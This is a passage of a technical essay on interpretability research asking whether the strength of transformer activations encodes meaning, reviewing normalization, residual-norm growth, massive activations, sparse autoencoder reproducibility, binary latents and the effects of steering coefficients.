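The fixed component acts as a reference, so it has to be steady. A strength of 1 with a reference of 50 gives the same normalized position as a strength of 2 with a reference of 100. With a threshold of 0.015, the next layer can distinguish strengths 1 and 2 correctly as long as the reference stays between about 67 and 133. Codes with more levels tolerate less variation. For example, the reference must stay between about 89 and 111 for a threshold of 0.045 to separate strengths 4 and 5.

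The vector's total length can vary more if the reference has a constant strength along its own direction, r. Suppose that strength is 100. A neuron with weight 1 on u and −0.015 on r computes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 at the lower level and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 at the upper level. Rescaling the vector changes the size of these sums but not their signs, even when other features make the vector longer.

The formula that Mao and colleagues give for Llama's neurons has no bias, so each neuron switches on at around zero. A neuron can switch at a strength of 1.5 only by comparing one part of the activation with another.

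### Whether ordinary tokens have a reference

The simplest candidate is the length of the whole vector. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that residual-stream norms were tightly concentrated in seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and infers that all functional roles must be expressed through directions. This doesn't exclude magnitude coding, because if every vector has a length of about 100, moving from 1 to 2 along u changes the vector's direction by about 0.6 degrees. The paper used 40 prompts per model and averaged over layers, so it is weaker evidence about individual tokens. Length would be a poorer reference in Gemma models, whose norms varied more in Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements.

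Even when an activation's length stays steady, changes in its other content can shift its position along u. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 100 typically has a component of about 1.6, positive or negative, along any given direction, which is more than the gap between levels 1 and 2. To distinguish the levels, the network would have to keep most of its other features nearly perpendicular to u or use a much larger gap.

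But larger gaps also change the other features' shares of the vector, because all features share one divisor. For example, two perpendicular components of lengths 3 and 4 make up 0.6 and 0.8 of a vector of length 5. If the first doubles to 6, the second's share falls to 0.55, although the second feature itself has not changed. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) studies this kind of interference. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* cites an argument that a network can prevent it by keeping each independent group of directions at a fixed length. A network that did this strictly could not use magnitude coding within those groups. However, if the levels are as small as 1 and 2 beside a reference of 100, the other features' shares change by only about 0.015%.

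### Growth from layer to layer

Residual stream vectors also get longer as they pass through a model. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured this in several language models. In the 48-layer GPT2-XL, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which would compound to a factor of about 4.9.

A fixed-size signal written by an early layer therefore shrinks as a share of the vector's length. If its strength is 2 and the vector's length is 100 at layer 5, its share falls from 2% to 0.4% by layer 41. After 16 layers, a signal of strength 2 has the same share that a signal of strength 1 had at layer 5. Later layers needn't misread the signal, because each has its own weights and training can fit its threshold to its depth.

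Interference is harder to correct. If it grows in proportion to the norm, levels that were four standard deviations apart at layer 5 are 0.8 apart at layer 41, and the chance of misreading an interior level rises from 4.6% to 68%. A network could prevent this by amplifying the signal between those layers, which Heimersheim and Turner consider plausible for information that has to last.

They suggest that the growth may be useful because it makes old information fade. To erase a feature, a layer has to subtract exactly the amount present, but it receives only the normalized vector, which doesn't include that amount. Making new features 4.5% larger is easier. This is a guess, but they have better evidence that the growth is at least partly built into the weights. The norms of the attention weights grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When they fed random inputs of constant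 length into the feed-forward layers, which contain the model's neurons, the outputs still grew with depth between layers 30 and 43.

Newer measurements show that the norm also grows in other models, but at no common rate. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by factors of 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed, while *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth that often reaches several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers. Much of the change may happen near the start and end of the network. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that the first and last layers changed the norm a lot and the middle ones very little, and *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found a sharp rise in roughly the last quarter of Qwen3 models. If so, the middle layers would be the best place for a magnitude code because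 the norm is most stable there.

Differences in norm between tokens at the same layer are a greater problem than average growth in the norm. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a layer can match its output to the stream's norm only on average, so it writes too little when a token's norm is unusually large and too much when it is unusually small. If a layer writes level 2 on a token with norm 200, a later layer calibrated for a norm of 100 reads it as level 1.

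### Massive activations

The largest and steadiest components in many models are massive activations, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) describes them as single entries 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than typical values in the same layer. They can stay nearly constant whatever the text is about, and they act as built-in biases that steer attention towards particular tokens. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks because they receive a large share of attention from later tokens, although they usually contain little relevant information. The most common attention sink is the first token.

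*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer in each model, after which the residual stream passes them on. Mao and colleagues studied how that layer produces them. In Llama-3.2-1B, the layer is in the second block. For one sequence of random tokens, one entry of its normalized input was 8.8 on the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 on the others. Each Llama neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the same input, so when one entry is large enough to dominate both sums, the output grows with the square of that entry. Outputs reached about 400 on the first token. Mao and colleagues found a similar entry in five other models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

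This looks like a direction whose meaning depends on magnitude, with low values on ordinary tokens and a high value that creates a sink. Two interventions by Mao and colleagues complicate this interpretation. When they fed random vectors into the layer, placing the largest value in the special entry produced massive outputs, while placing it in either of two other entries did not. A high value in the right entry therefore seems to be sufficient. They also changed the entry on the first token of ten real sentences and measured how much attention it then received.

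| Value of the entry on the first token | Share of attention in the next block |
|---|---|
| 8.8 (unmodified) | 89% |
| −2.5 or higher | about 89% |
| −7.5 or lower | about 46% |

The response has a sharp step, but not at a value that separates sinks from ordinary tokens. The first token was still a sink when the entry was 0 or 1, which are normal values for an ordinary token, so other parts of its vector must help identify it. Mao and colleagues also didn't examine whether ordinary values of the entry have their own meaning, which magnitude coding would require.

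Normalization probably contributes to the flat part of the response. If the rest of a vector has a length of 20, an entry of 100 is 98.1% of the vector's total length, and an entry of 400 is 99.9%. After normalization, the next layer therefore receives nearly the same value for both. The same limit applies as a steering coefficient grows. Along such a direction, a layer can easily distinguish a massive value from an ordinary one but can't distinguish several levels of massive value.

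This insensitivity may be one reason the values get so large. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that a large entry does the model little harm in the forward pass, because later blocks respond far more to a vector's direction than to its scale. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that massive activations also make a model more stable by moving its activations away from the points where its nonlinear functions bend. In their training runs, the rise of massive activations closely followed the model's accuracy under small, deliberately harmful changes to its input vectors, which fits the proposal but is only a correlation.

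A massive activation with a constant value of 400 would be an excellent reference for distinguishing magnitude levels 1 and 2, but most tokens don't have one. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that Llama-3.1-8B has massive activations mainly at the first position. Qwen-2.5-7B also has them elsewhere, but they still seem to be rare in Qwen models. In a test on activations from the models behind a released set of Qwen SAEs, about 0.8% had norms more than five times the median, and nearly all of these exceeded 20 times the median.

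### How one direction can take over a sparse autoencoder

A small number of massive activations can account for most of a layer's variance. Suppose one entry is 1,000 for 0.8% of tokens and 0 for the rest, and the variances of all other entries sum to 100. That one entry has a variance of about 7,900, almost 99% of the total. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

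When one direction dominates the variance, the usual measure of an SAE's accuracy is misleading, because an SAE that reconstructs only that direction gets a nearly perfect score. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, which is where most of the information about the text should be. Rescaling each vector before encoding it, as Gao and colleagues did, largely removes the discrepancy.

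The latents that seemed most important were also the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points and ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In the five most affected models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

They explain this geometrically. Suppose the activation has strength 100 along a direction v. An SAE can represent it with one latent along v at strength 100, or with two latents, each at strength 100, that tilt 60 degrees away from v on opposite sides. These contribute (50, 87) and (50, −87), which add up to (100, 0). A tilt of 45 degrees works equally well, with both latents at 71. Removing one of the tilted latents leaves an error of 87 (or 50, at 45 degrees) in a direction where the original activation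 had no component, so each latent looks very important. A latent's strength depends on which solution the training run found, and doesn't measure the intensity of any property.

TopK training does not favor either solution, provided the extra latents fit within its limit. An L1 penalty favors the single latent, which has a strength of 100, over the pair at 60 degrees, which has a total strength of 200. The penalty causes shrinkage, but it can also make the most important directions much more reproducible. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

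Their main remedy is to subtract the dominant component from each activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of recurring latents among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the reconstruction error outside the component, by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. It freed latents for ordinary content, because in three models a standard SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents on the dominant component whenever a massive activation occurred. In two Gemma models, where that component was weaker, the important latents were already reproducible and changed little.

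The bypass also helps research on magnitude because it records the position along the dominant direction as an ordinary number, with no threshold that could remove weak values. But Delisle and Tan match latents by the similarity of their directions, so their results show that the bypass makes directions more repeatable, not that it makes the strengths along them more accurate.

### Adding length that the output ignores

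Some neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues call entropy neurons, use the shared divisor in a model's last normalization step. They have large output weights but write almost entirely to directions that have almost no direct effect on the next-token scores. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions are like this, yet training preserved the large weights that write to them.

The cat, dog and car classifier from the previous section, whose final vector was (2, 1), can illustrate this. Suppose the vector has a third entry that the classifier ignores, and a normalization step rescales every vector to a length of 2.24. This step leaves (2, 1, 0) unchanged. But if a neuron adds 3.87 to the third entry before normalization, the length doubles to 4.47, and normalization halves every entry. The probability of a cat then falls from 66.5% to 50.6%, as it did when the original vector was half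 as long.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the measurement with the LayerNorm divisor fixed at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it, which is strong evidence that the entropy neurons act through normalization. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

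The neurons seem to protect the model from overconfidence. When GPT-2 small was given a 100-token passage twice in a row, its predictions became very confident the second time. Holding one entropy neuron down to its average activation from the first pass reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making them considerably less confident. On ordinary text, the same neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

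An entropy neuron uses intensity coding, since a stronger activation means less confidence. It also lengthens the vector, so normalization shrinks every other strength, which could interfere with magnitude codes elsewhere in the vector. This does no harm at the last layer, because halving all the scores doesn't change which token is most likely. But an earlier component that lengthened the vector in the same way could turn a level 2 into a level 1. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes GPT-2 models with LayerNorm removed. These models still have the entropy neurons, with large weights and little direct effect on the scores, but lack the normalization step through which the neurons acted. Such models could help test whether a suspected magnitude code depends on normalization.

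### Does normalization rule out magnitude coding?

Normalization prevents the next layer from identifying a property by the length of a whole vector, or by the strength of a component that makes up nearly all of the vector. Smaller components can still have several readable levels of strength, so normalization doesn't remove all information about magnitude. It is less clear whether these levels would be readable in a trained model. The known norms of ordinary tokens may be steady enough for two or three levels, but interference could easily exceed the gap between them.

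Rescaling causes a further problem for codes that a network has to decode in steps. The toy model of Csordás and colleagues stored the sequence K, M, K as (1.16, 0.4), and recovered it by repeatedly choosing the larger entry and subtracting that token's contribution. Halving the vector gives (0.58, 0.2), in which K is still larger. But subtracting the usual 1 for K then gives (−0.42, 0.2), and subtracting 0.4 for M gives (−0.42, −0.2), so the third token is decoded as M instead of K. The network would have to halve the amounts it subtracts too, but a transformer layer has no direct access to the scale. Heimersheim and Turner's measurements suggest that models can sometimes overcome this obstacle. Norms fell with depth in parts of some models from the research group EleutherAI, which could happen if those models had learned to predict the scale well enough to cancel earlier outputs.

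Researchers looking for any such code would do better to sort texts by strength after normalization, because the code depends on strength relative to the length of the whole vector. A raw strength of 2 on a vector of length 50 reaches the next layer at a different level than the same strength on a vector of length 100. A plot of raw strengths could therefore blur two levels that differ after normalization, or split one level into two clusters.

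## What is lost when activation strength is reduced to on or off

Researchers can also test what activation strength means by replacing every value of a latent or neuron with one of two fixed values, off or on, and measuring what gets worse. The model's predictions should get worse if later layers use strength, but change little if it carries only noise or differences of degree that those layers ignore.

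A rise in loss doesn't show what the layers used strength for. Suppose a latent uses intensity coding, where level 1 means a 5% chance that the next word is Arabic and level 2 means a 95% chance. If the levels are equally common and a single "on" value replaces both, the best available prediction is 50%, and the average loss rises from 0.20 to 0.69. The loss rises by the same amount if the latent uses magnitude coding, with level 1 meaning French and level 2 meaning Basque, each with 95% reliability.

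A small loss is also ambiguous if researchers train new binary latents instead of rounding the strengths of existing ones. Suppose French is at position 1 along a direction and Basque is at position 2. An ordinary SAE would represent both with one latent. A binary SAE could use two latents of size 1 along the same direction, one active above 0.5 and the other above 1.5. Together they would reconstruct both positions exactly, so nothing would be lost even though strength identified the language. The latent with the higher threshold would be active only on Basque, so this kind of training could reveal a magnitude code. If the direction represented a gradable property instead, that latent would only mark a higher degree of the property.

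### Training latents with two values

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained latents that are either on or off because many SAE latents make sense only when strongly active. Their encoder works like a TopK SAE's but replaces each of the k surviving values with 1, so an active latent always adds the same vector to the output. To compute gradients through the step from 0 to 1, they use the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth version of the step.

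Most of their experiments use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. They trained binary and continuous versions on two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B.

One continuous latent in the smaller model illustrates the problem Quirke and colleagues wanted to solve. In the top 70% of its range, it was active inside docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write within Python code. Below that, it was active in a wider variety of texts that weren't code. They call this polysemanticity, but they don't identify a property that the weakly activating texts share, so this latent isn't evidence of magnitude coding.

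A language model wrote an explanation of each binary and continuous latent from examples across its activation range. It then used the explanation to separate texts or tokens that activated the latent from others that didn't. In SmolLM2-135M, binary latents scored as well as or better than continuous ones at every layer and every k when each latent counted equally. However, binary transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than continuous ones did when put into the model.

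The binary latents also lost their advantage when Quirke and colleagues weighted the scores by how often each latent was active, and the continuous latents scored slightly better. Suppose nine latents are each active on 1% of tokens and score 0.9, while a tenth is active on 50% and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.86, but the weighted average is only 0.56. The binary transcoders had more latents like the tenth. In layer 9, the most frequent binary latent was active on over half of all tokens, while no continuous latent was active on more than 10%.

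In the larger model, by contrast, binary latents scored higher even after weighting, 0.80 to 0.66 when the language model judged single tokens and 0.70 to 0.67 when it judged whole passages. This was a single training run, but it suggests that the negative result in the smaller model may be less general than it seemed.

A latent can also score highly even if it fails to activate on some relevant words. One binary latent with a perfect score responded to words about searching but was inactive on several instances of them. The scoring didn't penalize these omissions because it compared active examples with random inactive ones, which rarely included such words. Since a binary latent can't respond weakly, some of its advantage may come from staying inactive on borderline cases.

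### Where the information may have gone

Quirke and colleagues suspect but can't prove that training moved the information in weak activations into the frequent, uninterpretable latents. If so, polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate, because removing it from one place makes it appear in another.

One of their experiments does show that the model uses information in poorly explained latents. They divided a binary transcoder's latents into groups by interpretability score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and set one group at a time to zero. Nearly every group had the same effect on the model's loss, except for two groups with very high scores, which seemed to matter more. The experiment doesn't show that the information in the poorly explained latents came from weak activations.

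The frequent latents could equally have come from variation among strong activations. If a continuous latent has strengths of 4, 5 and 6, a binary latent fixed at 5 is off by 1 on the 4 and the 6. If many latents tend to be too high or too low on the same tokens, one extra latent that corrects them all could help on half of all tokens. Those tokens would have no topic in common, so the extra latent would look uninterpretable, even though it would represent intensity in a new form rather than a mixture of meanings. Quirke and colleagues could test this by checking whether the frequent latents predict the continuous transcoder's weak activations or the variation among its strong ones.

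The frequent latents might also depend on the training method. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained binary latents on Llama 3.2-1B and 3B without limiting each token to k active latents. Instead, they penalized latents for varying together and penalized the entropy of the latents' average activity across a batch, which discourages latents that are active on a large share of inputs. They report that this avoided dense latents. In layer 11 of the 1B model, 3,882 binary latents had an explanation that fitted at least some test examples, compared with 2,540 latents for a TopK SAE.

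The binary latents had a lower average interpretability score, though, at 0.36 compared with 0.44, so some of what Quirke and colleagues found in frequent latents may have ended up in many rarer ones. The comparison also involves more than binarization, because Cho and colleagues assigned each active binary latent a strength based on its rarity, ranking frequent latents below every active rare one. This reduces the influence of frequent latents on the score even if they remain in the dictionary.

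Cho and colleagues also suggest that different features may share a direction and differ only in magnitude, and that binary latents could separate them where continuous SAEs can't. They expect binary latents to split continuous attributes, such as colour values, into several units too. Both processes would increase the number of latents, so the rise they found from 3,012 active latents in layer 5 to 6,120 in layer 14 doesn't favour either explanation. A better test would be to find binary latents with nearly parallel directions and check whether they mark different properties or degrees of the same one.

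### Step functions inside a circuit

A dictionary of latents only approximates a model, so the latents' activation strengths may matter less for the model's computation than for the reconstruction. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, binarized values inside the model itself. They trained transformers on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, attention channels, or points where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream.

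Gao and colleagues argue that knowing when a node is active is not enough to explain it. An explanation must also account for how strongly the node is active, or claim that its strength doesn't matter. To test the second option, they put a step function at every node:

output = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise

Each node's starting values for ℓ and r were whichever of three candidate pairs harmed task performance least. Each pair came from a threshold set a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the node's observed range, with ℓ the average of the values below the threshold and r the average of those above it. Training then gradually changed each node's response from its original form to a step.

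They could often binarize a circuit this way, but the results were very noisy. Binarizing tended to work better in models with more total parameters but the same number of nonzero ones. It also tended to work better in models with more nonzero parameters, even though their circuits were larger and in that sense harder to interpret. One possible reason is that a model with few connections has to convey more through each of them.

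Some nodes did not seem reducible to on or off. In a circuit that closes Python lists, the value of one residual stream entry indicates whether a token is outside a list, inside a flat list, or inside a nested list. An attention head computes this value by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens. A later head makes the model write two closing brackets only when the value exceeds a threshold.

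This structure should make the model mistake long nested lists for flat ones. If each open bracket contributes 1, a flat list with one bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But a nested list with two brackets in 40 tokens averages only 0.05, which is below the threshold. Gao and colleagues found that long nested lists made the full model close too few brackets, and that the errors followed the strength of this entry. Similarly capable models with ordinary dense weights made the same mistake.

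This is strong evidence that a trained model can use the strength of one entry to choose between outputs. It is weaker evidence of magnitude coding, because nesting depth is an ordered quantity. The circuit measures how deeply the list is nested and then applies a threshold.

Binarizing the same node can also be misleading even when it succeeds. Suppose the node's three values are 0, 1 and 2 and are equally common. A starting threshold of 1.5 gives ℓ = 0.5 and r = 2, which merges "outside" with "flat" but keeps "nested" separate. That could be enough for this task, because the model only has to choose between one closing bracket and two. Someone judging the binarization by its low task loss would then miss the node's third meaning, which might matter elsewhere.

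Gao and colleagues describe a stricter requirement from an earlier method called causal scrubbing. If two values of a node have the same meaning, exchanging them should not affect performance. Their circuits met this requirement on some tasks but not all. Exchanging values also keeps the node at values it naturally takes, whereas a step function can set it to an average value that never occurs. If a node's meaning does depend on magnitude, exchanging values within a range should not affect performance, but exchanging values between ranges should replace one behaviour with another.

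### Binarized latents as inputs to a classifier

Classification often needs less information than reconstruction. Suppose a latent is 0 when a property is absent and either 1 or 9 when it is present. Replacing every active value with 5 gives a squared error of 16 on each active input, but a classifier can still detect the property perfectly.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used binarized latents from Gemma 2 models to detect toxic text, harmful prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They summed each latent's strength over all the tokens in a text, then replaced the total with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise. A linear classifier used these values. In tests of toxicity detection in several languages with varying amounts of training data, the classifier scored 0.85–0.90 (1 is perfect), compared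 with 0.80–0.85 for a probe on the model's activation at the last token.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing strength, because the classifier also had information from every token. The threshold applies to a latent's total across tokens, so it doesn't cleanly separate strong activations from weak ones. A latent at 0.3 on four tokens totals 1.2 and counts as on, while a latent at 0.9 on one token counts as off. When Gallifant and colleagues kept only the 20 or 50 strongest latents per token, binarization could make the classifier worse. They recommend binarizing the full set mainly because it performs about as well as the best of these selections and takes less computation.

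Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE latents on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly using the last token of each text and up to 128 selected latents. They found that binarizing the latents did not significantly help, which does not show that it hurt. The two papers therefore conflict less about binarization than about whether SAE latents make better classifiers.

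Access to more tokens probably explains part of that disagreement. On a subset of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes beat the standard methods 2.2% of the time when they used only the last token. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the competing probes could use the whole text too. The studies also differ in their tasks, the number of latents and how they selected them.

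Neither result shows how the language model uses strength. A probe for toxicity can work without differences in strength that the model relies on to predict the next word. If French activates a latent at strength 1 and Basque activates it at strength 2, a probe for "French or Basque" would still work after the latent is binarized, but a probe for Basque would lose the only difference between the two languages. A test for magnitude coding therefore has to use a classification task that separates properties that might share a direction.

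Newly trained binary latents can even help a probe, because activation strength was informative. If one latent turns on above a strength of 1 and another above 2, a linear probe can isolate the range between them. Quirke and colleagues tested probes that used only a few latents from SmolLM2-135M. They write that binary transcoders did worse before further training and better after it, but their table shows the binary version ahead in three of four layers both times. In layer 9, it scored 66.9 against 60.3 before the extra training. The gain might come from separating ranges of strength or simply from cleaner latents, and the scores don't show which.

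### How many levels are enough

Cho and colleagues roughly measured how much is lost when a latent can only be on or off. They combined several binary units into one latent with more possible strengths. For example, two units give the four levels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They kept the number of combined latents the same and measured the reconstruction error in layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B.

| Binary units per latent | Levels | Reconstruction error (× 10⁻³) | Active latents | Average interpretability score |
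|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11.0 | 5,464 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.7 | 4,195 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.0 | 3,023 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 | 2,841 | 0.376 |

Going from two levels to four gave three quarters of the improvement in reconstruction seen between two and 16. Four levels therefore seem to capture much of what strength adds. But each extra binary unit also has its own encoder weights, so some of the improvement may come from a more flexible encoder. The measurement covers one layer and doesn't show how many levels the language model needs to make its predictions.

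Quirke and colleagues also cite Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), who rounded the strengths of trained SAE latents to 8 bits to describe activations efficiently. Eight bits allow 256 levels rather than two. Over a range from 0 to 10, neighbouring levels would be about 0.04 apart, so French at 1 and Basque at 2 would remain easy to distinguish. Rounding this fine would preserve almost any plausible magnitude code, so its success wouldn't show whether one exists.

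Rounding one latent at a time to two, three, four and more levels would be more informative. The squared error falls in proportion to 1/m² for m levels if the latent's strengths are spread evenly over a range, but it almost disappears at three levels if they form three tight clusters. An average over thousands of latents, like the one in the table, would hide such a drop. Quirke and colleagues suggest dictionaries that mix binary and continuous latents, in which the number of levels for each latent could be learned during training. Researchers would still have to examine the texts at each level, since three clusters could be three languages or three depths of nesting.

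## What happens as a steering coefficient grows

In steering experiments, researchers add a direction to a model's activations with larger and larger coefficients and compare the outputs. Unlike rounding a latent's strength, steering usually pushes it well outside the range that ordinary text produces. At some point the output often changes in kind. This change alone doesn't show that a large magnitude means something different from a small one, because a threshold in a later layer could also cause it, as could activations unlike any that occurred in training.

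### Adding a direction and clamping a latent

The simplest steering method replaces an activation h with h + cv, where v is a direction and c is the steering coefficient. If h is at position 4 along v, a coefficient of 10 moves it to 14. A common choice for v is the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on texts that don't.

Clamping instead fixes a latent at a chosen strength. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error it leaves, changed one latent's strength in the reconstruction from f to k, and added the error back. This changes the activation by (k − f)d, where d is the latent's decoder direction. Clamping a latent at 10 adds 10d where the latent was off but only 6d where it was at 4. This removes the natural differences in the latent's strength between tokens,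 which adding a constant would preserve.

Papers measure steering coefficients in different units, so a coefficient of 10 in one can be weaker than a coefficient of 2 in another. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of a latent's maximum strength on the SAE's training data. Other researchers multiply a vector by the coefficient, so the strength also depends on the vector's length. The effect on the next layer depends on the size of the addition relative to the activation. Suppose activations have a length of 100 and two latents have maximum strengths of 10 and 40. Clamping each at ten times its maximum gives strengths of 100 and 400, which are one and four times the length of the original activation. Dividing these strengths by the norm of the residual stream would make them comparable and account for the norm's growth with depth.

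### Why the effect saturates

The next layer reads the steered activation only after normalization. Rescaling it to length 1 gives

(h + cv)/|h + cv| = (h/c + v)/|h/c + v|

As c grows, the direction of h + cv approaches that of v, because dividing the sum by c gives v + h/c, and h/c shrinks towards zero. If v has length 1 and h is perpendicular to it, the share of v is c/√(c² + |h|²) and the share of h is |h|/√(c² + |h|²), which is close to |h|/c when c is much larger than |h|. The table shows both shares for an activation of length 10.

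| Coefficient c | Share of v | Share of the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

Doubling the coefficient from 1 to 2 almost doubles v's share of the activation, while doubling it from 100 to 200 raises that share by only 0.4%. At high coefficients, the activation mostly changes by losing everything other than v, including the content of the prompt.

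*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves a similar limit for a whole transformer. Each later layer receives a normalized vector, so its output stays bounded however large c becomes, while cv passes unchanged along the residual stream. As c grows, the final normalization therefore shrinks both h and the later layers' contributions, and the next-token scores approach those that v alone would produce, whatever the prompt.

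Extreme coefficients can reveal only a limited amount about magnitude coding, because later layers then have almost no influence on the output. If those layers decode positions 1 and 2 along a direction as French and Basque, steering with a coefficient of 1,000 won't show it.

### Coefficients with little effect

Small coefficients often leave the output unchanged. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp latents outside their natural range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a natural text activates several related latents together, while clamping changes only one. Suppose a later neuron activates only when its inputs from five latents related to San Francisco total at least 4, and each latent has a natural maximum of 1. A text about the Golden Gate Bridge could bring the total to 5. With the other four latents off, the bridge latent would have to reach four times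 its natural maximum to activate the neuron, which would still be responding to the same property.

Some small effects also don't show up in sampled text because, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out, a concept's probability can change while its tokens remain too unlikely to appear. They sampled 384 completions at each coefficient, 32 for each of 12 prompts. If the chance that a completion expressed the concept rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, the expected number among 384 would rise from 0.04 to 0.4. Most experiments would find none before or after the increase. A researcher could detect it by measuring token probabilities directly.

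### The graded range

The effect of steering often grows steadily as the coefficient increases. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and politics, using steering factors from −20 to 20. Factors between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Within that range, a latent for opposition to abortion increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a latent for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%.

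Some of the side effects were as large as the intended ones. Raising a latent for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The anti-abortion latent increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration latent changed them by only 3.9%. A researcher who recorded only anti-immigration answers might conclude that the anti-abortion latent represented hostility to immigration. Durmus and colleagues suggest that correlations between the underlying concepts may explain such effects. A latent's meaning need not change with steering strength for them to occur.

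Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how the effect of steering changed with the coefficient for 12 concepts, including joy, depression and evil, in 11 language models. The share of completions that a judge model classified as expressing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at low coefficients, then rising steeply and leveling off. A single property can produce such a curve, because probabilities can't exceed 1 and normalization limits the effect of v.

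Moderate steering can seem to do almost no harm. In a simplified model that predicts its training data perfectly, the loss has no slope at a steering coefficient of c = 0, so a small coefficient increases the loss in proportion to c². Doubling the coefficient quadruples this increase but only about doubles the change in the concept's probability. At small enough coefficients, the intended effect is therefore much larger than the loss of quality. All the models tested showed this U-shaped loss curve around c = 0.

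Braun describes useful steering as an effect that scales monotonically over a limited range and may saturate beyond a model-dependent maximum. If moving along a direction substantially changed its meaning, fine-grained steering would not be possible. Smooth control is therefore evidence against magnitude coding, but only within the tested range and for the measured behaviour.

An average response can also hide differences between inputs. In earlier work, the same steering vector increased a behaviour on some inputs and reduced it on others. Braun built on this work by studying steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. An inconsistent response may therefore occur because a single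 straight direction represents the behaviour poorly, not because the direction's meaning depends on magnitude.

### When the behaviour changes

In the best-known change of behaviour, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues also reported results for other latents.

| Latent | Strength, as a multiple of its maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in computer code | 3 | The model invented an error message for correct code |
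| Errors in computer code | −5 | The model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without its error |
| Transport infrastructure | 5 | The model mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | The model described itself as the bridge |

The results for code errors fit intensity coding surprisingly well. An ordinary latent can't have a negative strength, so −5 is as unnatural as any value above 1. Yet the direction seems to have kept one meaning on both sides of its natural range, since a large positive value made the model treat correct code as faulty and a large negative value made it treat faulty code as correct.

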